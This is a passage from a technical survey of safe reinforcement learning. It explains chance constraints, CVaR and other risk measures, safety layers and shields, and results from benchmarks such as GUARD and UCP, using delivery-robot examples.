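Here c is the current cost, and g is a learned estimate of how much each part of the action will change it. Suppose the delivery robot's current cost is 0.3, g is 0.5, and the policy proposes moving towards the vase at a speed of 0.8. The predicted cost is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7, which is over the limit of 0.5. The layer reduces the speed to 0.4, which lowers the predicted cost to 0.5. If the proposed action is within the limit, the layer doesn't change it.

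The layer's main weakness is that it predicts only one step ahead. By the time it predicts a collision, it may be too late for braking to help a heavy robot moving at full speed. Zhao and colleagues also include USL, which corrects the action using a learned estimate of all future cost.

Control theory offers a more rigorous solution, the *control barrier function*. The designer chooses a function h that is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In its usual discrete-time form, each action must satisfy

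h(s_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − α) h(s_t), with 0 < α ≤ 1.

So if h starts at or above 0, it stays there. For the delivery robot, h could be the distance to the nearest vase minus 10 cm. With α = 0.2, a robot with a margin of 50 cm must still have at least 40 cm after the next step, then 32 cm, and so on. The robot slows down as it approaches the vase and never gets closer than 10 cm. For a heavy robot, h must also depend on speed, or the robot may reach a state where no available action satisfies the inequality.

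Both kinds of correction depend on a model of what actions do, and they can fail if the model is wrong. They also make scores harder to interpret. A policy that proposes an action leading to a collision at every step could get a perfect safety score because the filter prevents each collision. A benchmark should therefore record both the proposed action and the one the robot carried out.

### Which conditions can replace which

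In their 2024 survey, Wachi and colleagues examine whether some safety objectives can be treated as versions of others. They say one condition *can be transformed* into another if, for every version of the first, some version of the second admits exactly the same policies. A condition is a *conservative approximation* of another if it admits only policies that the other admits, though possibly not all of them.

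The survey proves five relations:

| Condition | Replacement | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the expected number of unsafe steps | Limit on expected total cost | exact |
| Limit on expected total cost | Limit on expected cost at each step | exact, if the limits can depend on the policy |
| Joint chance constraint | Limit on the expected number of unsafe steps | conservative |
| Almost-sure budget per episode | Almost-sure limit at each step | exact, if the limits can depend on what has happened so far |
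| Almost-sure per-step limit that never changes | Almost-sure per-step limit that can change | exact |

A designer can turn a limit on unsafe steps into a limit on total cost by setting the cost to 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. A fixed limit is a special case of one that can change. The other three relations need more care, and the two "if" clauses are qualifications that are not in the theorems.

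The survey separates conditions on averages from almost-sure conditions and proves no relation between the two groups. An earlier paper, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023), instead rewrites a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps as an almost-sure limit at each step. It defines the cost of a step as the probability that the policy is in an unsafe state at that time. That probability is fixed for any given policy, so "almost surely" adds nothing, and the condition still limits an average.

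### From unsafe episodes to unsafe steps

The conservative approximation of the chance constraint rests on Boole's inequality. Let A_t be the event that the robot is in an unsafe state at step t, and let N be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. For any two events,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) ≤ P(A) + P(B).

Applying this repeatedly to all the steps gives

P(A_0 or A_1 or … or A_T) ≤ P(A_0) + P(A_1) + … + P(A_T) = E[N].

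The last equality holds because P(A_t) is the average of a variable that is 1 if step t is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and N is the sum of those variables. A policy with E[N] ≤ δ therefore satisfies the chance constraint.

A robot can satisfy the chance constraint and still exceed the same limit on its expected number of unsafe steps, because every step of a long violation adds to the count. For example, suppose a robot spends 20 steps in an unsafe state in 1% of episodes and none in the rest. Its probability of a violation is 0.01, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. With δ = 0.01, the robot satisfies the chance constraint, but its expected count is 20 times the limit. To meet that limit with 20-step violations, it could have them in at most one episode in 2,000.

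E[N] equals the probability that an episode contains a violation multiplied by the average number of violating steps in an unsafe episode. The gap between E[N] and that probability therefore depends on the environment. It is small if the robot bounces off obstacles and large if the robot can get stuck inside a hazard zone.

A designer can remove the gap by assigning a cost of 1 to the first unsafe step of an episode and 0 to later ones, with a flag in the state that shows whether a violation has already happened. The total cost is then 0 or 1, and its average is exactly the probability of a violation. However, the agent gets much less feedback, because the total cost is the same for one unsafe step as for 20.

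### What fixed limits leave out

The theorems on per-step limits are also less useful for benchmarks than they first appear. In the survey, Wachi and colleagues define each step's limit as a number given in advance. But their proof converts an almost-sure budget by setting the limit at each step to the remaining budget, which depends on what the agent has already done. It converts an expected-cost constraint by using the average remaining budget under the policy in question, so two policies can face different limits at the same step.

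Step limits set in advance can't always reproduce a budget for the whole episode. Suppose a task has two steps, each with a cost of 0 or 1, and the episode's budget is 1. The agent may incur a cost of 1 at either step, but not at both. To allow either choice, the limit at each step must be at least 1, but those limits also allow an agent to incur a cost of 1 at both steps and exceed the budget. Nothing in this example is random, so expected cost equals actual cost and the same argument applies to the conversion of expected cost.

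The 2023 paper by Wachi and colleagues leaves more room for limits that depend on the past, because it assumes that the agent learns each limit only when it reaches that step. To use such limits, a benchmark would have to add the remaining budget, z_t, to the state, as Sauté shows. A fixed rule that z_t must never fall below 0 is then enough. But every agent then receives an extra observation, so the environment is not quite the original one.

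If a benchmark publishes per-step limits in advance and they add up to no more than the budget, any policy that meets every limit also meets the budget. These limits can be far stricter than the budget itself. Spreading a budget of 25 evenly over 1,000 steps gives a limit of 0.025 per step. If each contact costs 1, an almost-sure limit of 0.025 forbids contact altogether. A limit of 0.025 on expected cost allows up to a 2.5% chance of contact at each step, but a robot that brushes a door frame once per episode, always at the same step, would violate it even though its total cost is only 1.

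These complications don't arise when the budget is zero, because even a limit on the average then forbids all violations and so allows the same policies as the stricter conditions.

### What the environment must supply

Strict limits demand more from an environment than a limit on average cost, because a single step can change the result.

The unsafe set needs an exact boundary. Counting a light graze as contact makes little difference to an average, but under a chance constraint it can turn a safe episode into an unsafe one. The benchmark also has to specify how often it checks for violations. Many simulators update the physics several times per action, so checking once per action can miss a brief collision.

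Every starting state must also leave the agent a way to stay safe. If 2% of random layouts put the robot so close to a vase that it can't stop in time, no method can meet a chance constraint of 1%, let alone an almost-sure one.

An agent can run out of safe actions later in an episode too. In the 2023 paper, Wachi and colleagues give the example of a state in which the limit is 0.1 and every action has a safety cost of 0.5. To deal with this, they assume that the best policy always stays below the limit by some fixed margin, and that the agent can use an emergency stop that returns it to the starting state. Their algorithm, MASE, uses the stop when it can't identify a safe action with enough confidence, and penalises the action that led there. They acknowledge that such a stop may be expensive, for example if a person has to rescue a robot from a remote place. A free emergency stop makes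 a task easier, so a fair comparison would give the stop to every method or to none.

The designer should also show that a policy with no violations exists. Otherwise, if every method fails, readers can't tell whether the methods are weak or the task is impossible. A hand-written controller that avoids all violations over many episodes is good evidence that such a policy exists. Proving it requires an argument about the dynamics, for example that the robot can always detect a hazard from farther away than its braking distance.

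Some common modelling choices make such a proof impossible. If the gusts that hit a simulated drone follow a normal distribution, there is always some chance of one strong enough to blow it into an obstacle. Many learned policies also draw their actions from a normal distribution, so they occasionally take extreme actions. The benchmark should therefore specify whether it tests a policy using these randomly drawn actions or only the average action.

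The environment should log every step. A researcher can then check whether each episode contained a violation, calculate the episode's total cost and largest single cost, and apply all three conditions to the same run.

### GUARD

GUARD builds on Safety Gym, adding drones, robot arms and several legged robots, and tasks such as chasing moving targets and keeping them out of a protected area. It has 72 predefined settings. Zhao and colleagues compared eight methods, all based on TRPO and with networks of the same size, so differences in their results are less likely to come from the underlying learner.

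Its hazards vary in ways that matter for strict limits. Some are zones the robot can pass through, and others are solid. Some stay still, while others, called ghosts, slowly move towards the robot. The robot can avoid a stationary hazard by keeping its distance, but with ghosts it has to keep finding an escape route. Eight ghosts could conceivably surround it, so it is less obvious that a policy with no violations exists.

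GUARD formally limits expected cost, but Zhao and colleagues set the target to zero for all the safe methods, which forbids any violation. CPO, PCPO and the Lagrangian methods had difficulty reaching that target. Once methods miss it, their ranking again depends on average cost. GUARD's main scores are reward, cost and cost rate, none of which gives the share of episodes with a violation.

The results for action correction are mixed. In their overview, Zhao and colleagues say that the safety layer and USL reduce cost more than CPO, PCPO and the Lagrangian methods do. But when they compare categories on four representative settings, the Lagrangian methods are the safest and the correction methods are the least safe. The results probably differ because the two comparisons emphasise different robots. The safety layer worked well on the drone and a three-jointed arm, but costs rose sharply on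 the four-legged Ant, whose movements the layer's linear model describes poorly.

GUARD also includes FAC, a Lagrangian method that learns a separate multiplier for each state to enforce limits state by state. FAC earned more reward than TRPO-Lagrangian but was generally less safe, especially on Ant and the snake-like Swimmer. A method designed for a stricter objective doesn't necessarily come closer to meeting it than one designed for a looser objective.

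Zhao and colleagues also report that most methods behaved more safely when ghosts replaced stationary hazards. This finding is hard to interpret because they divide each method's cost by the cost of unconstrained TRPO, which rose considerably with the ghosts. If TRPO's cost doubles and a safe method's cost rises by half, the safe method's relative cost falls by a quarter even though it has more violations.

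### Humanoids and drones

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues tested a chance constraint more directly in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In simulation, they trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl, and a small Crazyflie drone to reach changing targets among moving obstacles. They then ran the policies on the real robots without further learning.

To stay out of the unsafe set while walking, the humanoid must keep its base at least 0.67 m above the ground, stay within set tilt angles and keep its centre of pressure inside the area between its feet. While squatting, its base must stay above 0.4 m, and while crawling, its base and head must stay below 0.2 m. The drone must stay at least 0.1 m from obstacles and the edge of the arena. The tolerance δ was 0.1 for the humanoid and 0.05 for the drone, over 10-second episodes.

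Training directly on the chance constraint tended to stall, which Mestres and colleagues suggest may be because the signal is sparse. They used Boole's inequality instead. In the basic version, each unsafe step costs 1 − δ/(T + 1) and each safe step costs −δ/(T + 1), so the expected total is E[N] − δ, where N is the number of unsafe steps. Keeping that total at or below 0 guarantees that the chance constraint is met. They also smoothed the cost so that it rises as the robot approaches the boundary, which gives the agent a signal before any violation occurs.

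RSGF-RL resembles a safety layer but corrects policy updates instead of single actions. If an update computed by PPO would break a condition designed to keep expected cost within its limit, RSGF-RL replaces it with the closest update that satisfies the condition. This is partly meant to limit violations during training as well as afterwards.

In practice, the guarantee is much weaker than the value of δ suggests, because the experiments discount future costs by γ = 0.99 per step. With discounting, the paper's bound on the probability of a violation becomes

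δ × (1 − γ^(T+1)) / ((T + 1)(1 − γ)γ^T).

The humanoid makes 50 decisions a second, or 500 per episode. With δ = 0.1, the bound comes to about 3, which is no restriction because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound is this loose because a violation at the last step counts for less than 1% as much as one at the first. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are loose compared with the safety they observed, and that the experiments do not meet some of the theory's assumptions. The case for the method therefore rests on its measured results.

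The walking and squatting experiments used the right measure, the share of episodes with at least one violation, and trained with five seeds. In walking, RSGF-RL had far fewer unsafe episodes than ordinary PPO and eventually earned similar rewards. In squatting, it was safer than both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, and it earned more reward than CPO and about the same as PPO-Lagrangian. The comparison with PPO-Lagrangian is not entirely like for like, because that method's limit applied to the mean cost per step.

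In the squatting task, PPO with a fixed penalty for unsafe behaviour did about as well as RSGF-RL when the penalty had the right weight, but RSGF-RL did not require anyone to find that weight. In the drone task, PPO was penalised for coming too close to obstacles but still traded safety for reward, and increasing the penalties made training unstable. RSGF-RL earned a similar return with a low rate of violations throughout training.

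On the real drone, the policy avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside the arena. This shows that the behaviour can carry over from simulation, but a few successful flights are weak evidence that the policy meets a 5% tolerance. It would take 59 independent flights without a violation to be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below 5%.

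## Rare large losses and worst cases

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still have a few disastrous episodes. An almost-sure limit rules these out, but a policy also fails it by exceeding it slightly in one episode out of a million. Risk measures fall between these extremes because they account for how often costs are high and, in most cases, how high they are.

The risk can be in the return or in the cost. For example, a delivery robot might sometimes deliver no parcels, which is a risk in its return, or sometimes break a dozen vases, which is a risk in its cost. Reducing the risk in the return protects the vases only if breaking them lowers the reward.

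### Measuring the bad tail

Let C be the total cost of an episode and ε a small fraction, such as 0.1. The *value at risk* (VaR) is the lowest level that C exceeds with probability at most ε. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average of C over the worst fraction ε of episodes.

The erratic robot from the first section has a cost of 300 in five of every 100 episodes and none in the rest. Its VaR at 10% is 0, because only 5% of its episodes have any cost. Its CVaR at 10% is 150, because five of its worst ten episodes have a cost of 300 and the other five have none. If the bad episodes had a cost of 1,000, the VaR would still be 0 but the CVaR would rise to 500.

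Keeping VaR at or below a budget d is the same as requiring P(C > d) ≤ ε. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022) use this equivalence in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* to limit how often an agent exceeds its budget. Limiting CVaR to d is stricter, since any policy that meets this limit also has a VaR of at most d.

*Spectral risk measures* generalise CVaR. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard form:

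risk = ∫ q(u) σ(u) du, for u from 0 to 1.

Here q(u) is the cost that a fraction u of episodes do not exceed, and σ(u) is a weight that never falls as the cost rises and that adds up to 1. Equal weights give the plain average, while CVaR puts weight only on the worst fraction ε of episodes. A designer who cares about both the average and the worst cases can split the weight evenly between the plain average and CVaR, which gives the erratic robot a risk of (15 + 150)/2 = 82.5. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) applies such measures to agents that learn by acting and to agents that learn from stored data.

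Some papers use "CVaR 0.9" to mean the average of the worst 90% of episodes, and others use it to mean the average of the worst 10%. Readers need to know which meaning a paper uses before they compare its results with others.

Older work mostly measures risk in the return, R. *Variance* is the average squared distance of R from its mean, and a variance-penalised objective subtracts some multiple of it from the expected return. *Exponential utility* replaces the expected return with

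(1/β) log E[exp(βR)],

where a negative β makes the agent risk-averse (some authors reverse the sign). For β close to zero this is roughly E[R] + (β/2) Var(R), so it behaves like a variance penalty. For a strongly negative β, the worst outcomes dominate.

García and Fernández object that variance penalises unusually good outcomes as much as bad ones and can understate rare, severe losses. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, measured how large the error can be when a method assumes that costs follow a normal distribution. In a task where a four-legged robot has to run on a limited battery, the cost limit was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the trained policies' average cost. If costs were normally distributed with that average and spread, the policies would exceed the limit about once in a billion episodes, but they actually exceeded it about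 once in 500.

### Heger's example under six criteria

The ranking of Matthias Heger's two policies from the first section depends on the measure. The risky policy has the higher average return, 311 + 2γ, but its return can fall to 44 + 2γ. The steady policy always returns 310 + 2γ, so it has the better worst case.

Other measures also depend on how likely the low outcome is. Suppose its probability is 1% and the risky policy has only one other outcome, which must then be about 313.7 + 2γ. The table leaves out the 2γ, which is the same everywhere. Since these are returns, the worst outcomes are in the lower tail.

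| Criterion | Risky policy | Steady policy | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 311 | 310 | risky |
| Worst case | 44 | 310 | steady |
| VaR at 5% | 313.7 | 310 | risky |
| CVaR at 5% | 259.8 | 310 | steady |
| Mean minus 0.01 × variance | 303.8 | 310 | steady |
| Exponential utility, β = −0.01 | 300.7 | 310 | steady |

VaR at 5% is unaffected by the low outcome because that outcome's probability is below 5%. The parameters matter as much as the formulas. For example, under exponential utility with β = −0.001, the risky policy scores 310.6 and again ranks first.

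### Too much pessimism

Heger also proposed a learning rule for the worst case. Ordinary Q-learning estimates the average return that follows each action in each state. Heger's version keeps the lowest value it has come across:

Q(s, a) ← min( Q(s, a), r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the inner maximum is over the next action a′. An estimate can only fall, so one unlucky step lowers it for good, however many good results follow.

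Chris Gaskett tested Heger's rule in 2003 in a grid world with a cliff and random movement. According to García and Fernández, he found the rule so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. His own compromise mixes the best and worst next actions in the update. With an even mix, it was about as pessimistic as Heger's rule, but the agent reached the goal in some cases, which it did not do under Heger's rule. Heger also proposed a milder alternative that ignores low returns whose probability is below a set level.

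Ranking benchmark results by the worst observed episode would penalise the researchers who tested most thoroughly, because the worst result in a sample can only stay the same or get worse as the sample grows.

### Chance and ignorance

So far, the agent's world has been random but fixed, which García and Fernández call inherent uncertainty. They call it parameter uncertainty when the designer doesn't know the world's parameters, such as how slippery the floor will be.

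*Robust* objectives address ignorance of the parameters. The designer lists the possible dynamics in an uncertainty set 𝒫 and looks for the policy that does best under the worst of them:

maximise over π the minimum over P in 𝒫 of E[R], with the expectation taken under π and P.

Suppose a fast delivery robot earns a reward of 10 on a dry floor and 2 on a wet one, while a slow robot earns 7 on both. If 90% of floors are dry, the fast robot earns more on average, 9.2 against 7. The slow robot does better under the robust objective, which compares their worst cases, 7 against 2.

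*Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) also describes a *distributionally robust* objective, which takes the worst case over the possible probabilities of the models. If the designer knows only that between 5% and 20% of floors are wet, the fast robot earns at least 8.4 on average and is again the better choice. Using this knowledge about the probabilities makes the objective less conservative.

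General robust problems are computationally hard, so many methods assume that the worst dynamics can differ independently from state to state. This can make the policy overcautious. In the example, the robot would have to plan for a floor that is wet only where it needs to brake.

A robust objective still averages over random outcomes within each model, so a policy could have a good average in every model and terrible results in the worst 1% of outcomes in all of them. A robust objective also doesn't have to include a cost. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) defines a robust decision process by adding a set of possible dynamics and a constrained one by adding cost functions. A benchmark can include either or both.

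However, the two kinds of uncertainty are mathematically related. García and Fernández cite proofs that maximising exponential utility is equivalent to solving a certain robust problem.

### Limiting the excess, step by step

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, penalise only the part of an episode's cost that exceeds the budget b. Their constraint is

E[max(C − b, 0)] ≤ 0.

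Their algorithm, UCP, is a Lagrangian method with three main changes: the agent observes its remaining budget, the critics predict whole distributions, and the penalty applies to the excess. Training works like this:

1. The program draws a budget from 0 to 30 for each episode. The agent observes a running total that starts at −b and rises with each cost, so −10 means that 10 units remain.
2. The critics learn the distributions of future reward and future cost, each in the form of 100 quantiles.
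3. For each action it considers, the program adds the running total to every predicted future cost, replaces negative results with 0 and takes the average. This is the expected excess.
4. The policy shifts towards actions with a high expected reward minus λ times the expected excess.
5. The program measures the actual excess in finished episodes. It raises λ if the average is above a tiny tolerance and lowers λ otherwise, with a separate λ for each starting budget.

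For example, suppose the delivery robot has 10 units left. A shortcut leads to a future cost of 0, 0, 4 or 30, and a detour leads to 9, 9, 10 or 10, with each outcome equally likely. The shortcut has the lower average cost, 8.5 against 9.5. But its expected excess over the remaining 10 units is 20/4 = 5, while the detour's is 0, so UCP penalises only the shortcut.

Taken literally, the constraint is the almost-sure budget from the previous section, because the excess is never negative. Sauté RL has the same goal, but its penalty doesn't depend on the size of the excess. UCP's penalty grows with the excess, so the agent has a reason to keep a violation small when it can't avoid one.

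The excess also appears in a standard formula for CVaR, which Tangri and Calliess give as

CVaR at ε = minimum over η of ( η + E[max(C − η, 0)] / ε ).

Setting η to the budget b shows that CVaR is at most b + e/ε, where e is the average excess over the budget.

### What UCP achieves

Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested UCP on Safety-Gymnasium with five seeds and 1,000 episodes per seed. They report that it matched or beat every baseline in six speed-limit tasks and beat them all in sixteen navigation tasks. Some of that lead may come from general improvements to the learner that the baselines lacked, such as predicting reward over ten steps at a time.

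Their comparison of UCP with altered versions of itself is better evidence. These results are for a car that must reach goals among hazards, with a budget of 25:

| Version | Return | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCP | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| UCP trained for one budget only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| UCP with a limit on average cost | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
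| Plain Lagrangian version | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |

The cleanest comparison is between UCP and the version that limits average cost, since only the constraint differs. Limiting the excess instead of average cost lowered the return by 2% and cut the share of episodes over budget by about three quarters. By the formula above, the worst tenth of episodes have an average cost of at most about 31 under UCP and at least 46 under the average-cost version.

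The same pattern holds in ten navigation tasks where a small robot or car reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. UCP exceeded the budget in 8–21% of episodes, its single-budget version in 1–10%, and the three versions that limit average cost in 28–47%. However, UCP's loss of return was larger in some of the harder tasks. When the small robot had to press buttons, UCP's return was 13.4, compared with 21.4 for the plain Lagrangian version.

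Even the share of episodes over budget can be misleading, because it doesn't measure how far over they went. In one of the circle tasks, UCP and a version with a limit on average cost both exceeded the budget in 0.2% of episodes, and their average costs across all episodes were 5.0 and 4.5. In the episodes that went over, the average cost was 26 for UCP and 300 for the other version.

### When tail control fails

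Other researchers have had much less success on the same suite. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) counts a policy as tail-safe if its CVaR at 10% is within the budget of 25. On three navigation tasks, the paper tested five standard methods that limit average cost, and none was tail-safe. Costs in the worst tenth of episodes averaged 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget.

Ranking the methods by CVaR instead of average cost also changed their order. On the task in which the Point robot reaches goals among hazards, CPO was the only method whose average cost, 19, was within budget. But its CVaR was 139, higher than the 110 of TRPO-Lagrangian, whose average cost was 47.

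Tetteh and Fleming then tried stronger constraints, including adding the remaining budget to the state and using a critic that predicts CVaR. As the constraints tightened in the navigation tasks, return collapsed before the tail came within budget. In speed-limit tasks, several methods kept the tail within budget and still earned high returns. They suggest that a policy can control its tail only if episodes that are both safe and rewarding occur often enough, but caution that this is an association.

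The UCP results give some reason to doubt that the tasks alone explain the failure. On the same Point goal task, the single-budget version of UCP had a return of 23.3 and an average cost of 1.9. Costs are never negative, so the worst tenth can't average more than 1.9/0.1 = 19, which is within the budget. Tetteh and Fleming's best methods had returns of about 25 on that task, with CVaRs above 100. The same argument applies to the task in which Point pushes a box, where the single-budget version had a return of 10.8 and the same average cost. None of the methods that Tetteh and Fleming tested had a return above 0.6 on that task. However, UCP was trained for three times as many steps on these tasks, so the training may explain the difference as much as the constraint does. Its figures also pool five policies, and one of them might still fail on its own.

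The algorithms that target CVaR differ mainly in how they estimate it. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) compares methods that assume normally distributed costs, methods that use an upper bound on CVaR, and methods that learn quantiles. A paper may use a tail constraint in training without including a tail measure in its results. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) constrains the CVaR of cost, but Tetteh and Fleming point out that its Safety-Gymnasium tables report only average cost.

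Tangri and Calliess constrain VaR with a method called Canary. It relies on Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

P(C ≥ d) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (d − μ)²), for μ < d.

Guaranteeing a violation rate of at most 2% requires the average to be at least seven standard deviations below the limit, which makes Canary safe and very cautious. In a navigation task with a 2% tolerance, Canary averaged 1.1% violations and a return of 4.0 over the second half of training. CPO, with a constraint on the violation rate, averaged 6.0% violations and a return of 12.1, and a method that constrains CVaR averaged 1.5% and 6.4. Canary and the CVaR method each met the tolerance with 87% of seeds, so the CVaR method was equally reliable here and had a higher return.

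### What the environment must contain

An environment needs randomness that the agent can't remove. If the starting state, the dynamics and the policy are all deterministic, every episode has the same loss, so the average, VaR, CVaR and worst case are identical. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) added noise to the agent's actions in Safety-Gymnasium tasks to introduce risk. Random layouts also make episodes differ, but a skilled agent that sees every hazard may be able to avoid them all. Random gusts of wind or wheel slips leave some risk however skilled the agent is.

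The environment must also have a trade-off between a higher average and a safer tail, as in Heger's example. If the policy with the best average also has the mildest bad episodes, it is the best policy under every criterion.

Costs should reflect how severe an event is. If every unsafe step has a cost of 1, a scratch and a wreck count the same. A crash that ends the episode may even reduce the total cost, because no further costs can accumulate. In that case, the crash should have a large cost.

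For robust objectives, the environment must let the tester vary physical parameters such as friction, mass and delay. The benchmark should state the range that agents may train on and report results for each tested setting. Drawing a new friction value in every episode and averaging the results treats an unknown parameter as if it were random, and the average hides the setting in which a policy fails.

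### How many episodes a rare event takes

If a policy violates its limit in a fraction p of episodes, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent episodes is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p after n episodes without a violation is therefore 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 128 episodes, the number CRAX uses for each policy, the bound is about 2.3%.

| True violation rate | Clean episodes needed to rule it out with 95% confidence | Chance that 128 episodes contain no violation |
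|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 299 | 28% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 88% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 99% |

Measuring severity takes even more episodes. With 128 episodes, CVaR at 1% is computed from about one episode, and CVaR at 10% from about 13. Tetteh and Fleming's estimates are each computed from ten. The difference between 26 and 300 in UCP's circle task comes from about ten of the 5,000 episodes for each version, and a test with 128 episodes would probably have missed such episodes.

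Comparing two policies takes more episodes than checking one. A tester needs roughly 2,300 episodes of each policy to have an 80% chance of telling a 1% violation rate from a 2% rate at the usual 5% significance level. This is practical in a fast simulator. At 1,000 steps per episode, the test takes 2.3 million steps per policy, compared with 500 million for each training run in CRAX.

Training is harder because the agent must estimate the tail again after every update. Tangri and Calliess show that when CVaR is estimated from the worst fraction ε of N episodes, the relative variance of the estimate scales as 1/(εN). Moving from the worst 10% to the worst 1% therefore takes ten times as many episodes for the same relative precision. The relative variance of Canary's estimates instead scales as 1/(fN), where f is the fraction of episodes with any cost. As long as f is larger than ε, a smaller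 ε doesn't make these estimates noisier. Canary loses this advantage if cost arises only in accidents rarer than ε.

### Making rare events common

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of test episodes needed. The tester makes a dangerous event more frequent, then weights each episode by its true probability divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose a person steps into the delivery robot's path in one episode in 10,000. The tester raises this to one in ten, runs 1,000 episodes, and sees 20 collisions in 100 encounters. Each collision episode has a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001, so the estimated collision rate is 20 × 0.001/1,000, or one in 50,000. Ordinary testing would need about 50,000 episodes to see one collision.

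The estimate depends on the assumed frequency being right. If people actually step out once in 1,000 episodes, the estimate is ten times too low. The method helps only with hazards the tester thought of. If the tester changes many random events at once, the weights multiply, and a few episodes can dominate the result.

A simpler remedy is to make hazards frequent and leave out the weights. This gives the agent plenty of practice, but it changes the task. Suppose each collision has a cost of 1,000 and the budget is an average of 10. At the true frequency, the robot's average cost is 0.02, well within budget. In the test version it is 20, so the robot must slow down or take another route, and it may remain as cautious where hazards are rare and caution has little benefit. Because frequent hazards raise the average cost, even a method that limits only the average will learn to avoid them, so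 the environment no longer tests whether a method can deal with rare losses.

A benchmark with frequent hazards can still measure how well a policy reacts once a hazard appears. Researchers should then report collisions per encounter, which was 20% in the example, and leave estimating the rate per episode to someone who knows how often encounters happen.

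## Safety during learning

Most of the tests so far begin after training, but a method can cause hundreds of accidents before it reaches a safe final policy. A method can also train without accidents because a filter blocks every bad action, yet produce a policy that is dangerous without the filter.

### Counting the damage

There are three common ways to measure safety during training:

- *Total training violations*: the number of unsafe events, or their total cost, over the whole of training.
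- *Cost rate*: that total divided by the number of training steps.
- *Violations before a given reward*: the total up to the point where the policy's average return first reaches a target.

Suppose two delivery robots each train for 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, and each broken vase adds 1 to the safety cost. The less cautious robot breaks two vases per episode for the first 200 episodes and none afterwards. By episode 200, it delivers 20 parcels per episode. The more cautious robot breaks one vase every ten episodes throughout training and takes 1,000 episodes to reach 20 parcels per episode.

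| Measure | Bold robot | Timid robot |
|---|---|---|
| Vases broken in the first 2,000 episodes | 400 | 200 |
| Vases broken in all 10,000 episodes | 400 | 1,000 |
| Cost rate per 1,000 steps, over all 10,000 episodes | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| Vases broken before reaching 20 parcels | 400 | 100 |
| Vases broken per episode by the final policy | 0 | 0.1 |

The timid robot does better early in training, but the bold robot ends with the safer policy. Totals and rates also depend on when training stops. For example, the bold robot's cost rate keeps falling as training continues. Counting violations until the robot reaches a target reward avoids this dependence, but the measure is undefined for a robot that never reaches the target.

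If the experimenter pauses training to test the policy, the vases broken in those tests should count too, at least when the robot is real.

### What the designer has to supply

An agent that starts with no information about what is harmful can't avoid harm from the first step. If one of two identical buttons opens a door and the other tips over a shelf, the agent has to press one to find out which is which. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) argues that if the allowed actions depend on the state, some approximate model of which actions are unsafe is unavoidable.

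The information can take several forms:

| Prior knowledge | How it prevents early violations | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | predicts where an action could lead | the real system does something the model rules out |
| Safe starting policy | provides safe behaviour to improve in small steps | a small change turns out to be unsafe |
| Backup controller or emergency stop | takes over before a violation | takes over too late, or needs an expensive rescue |
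| Demonstrations | show actions that were safe in the recorded states | the agent reaches a state that nobody recorded |
| Regular safety function | lets the agent judge nearby states from those it has measured | harm begins abruptly, as at the edge of a staircase |

A safety function is regular if it changes gradually. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) uses a rule of this kind, in which a point x counts as safe if a known safe point z satisfies

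q(z) − ε − L·d(x, z) ≥ 0.

Here q is the safety value, and a point is safe if its q is at least 0. ε is a margin for error, L is the maximum rate at which q can change with distance, and d is the distance between the points. If q(z) is 0.6, ε is 0.1 and L is 2 per metre, everything within 0.25 m of z is safe. The robot can move there, take new measurements and extend the safe area.

MASE, Wachi and colleagues' emergency-stop algorithm, uses regularity in a similar way. It estimates the cost of each action and a margin of error, and allows an action only if the estimate plus the margin is within the limit. With a limit of 0.5, an action with an estimated cost of 0.3 is prohibited while the margin is 0.3, but allowed once more data reduces the margin to 0.1. The penalty for an emergency stop grows as the margins shrink, so the agent isn't penalized heavily for stops caused by a lack of data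 early in training. Wachi and colleagues report no violations in Safety Gym, even during training.

### One pass through a shield

A *shield* is a program that stops unsafe actions from reaching the robot. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) describe a version called action replacement in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It uses a function φ(s, a), which is 1 if the program has verified that action a is safe in state s and 0 otherwise. When φ(s, a) is 0, a second function ψ(s) supplies a safe replacement.

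Suppose the delivery robot is driving at 1 m/s straight toward a vase 0.9 m away. Every half-second it can coast, or it can accelerate or brake at 1 m/s².

1. The policy proposes coasting.
2. The shield predicts the result: the robot will be 0.4 m from the vase, still moving at 1 m/s.
3. The shield checks whether the robot could still stop from there. Braking from speed v takes v²/2 metres, which is 0.5 m here, so it couldn't. φ is therefore 0, even though the robot wouldn't touch the vase during this step.
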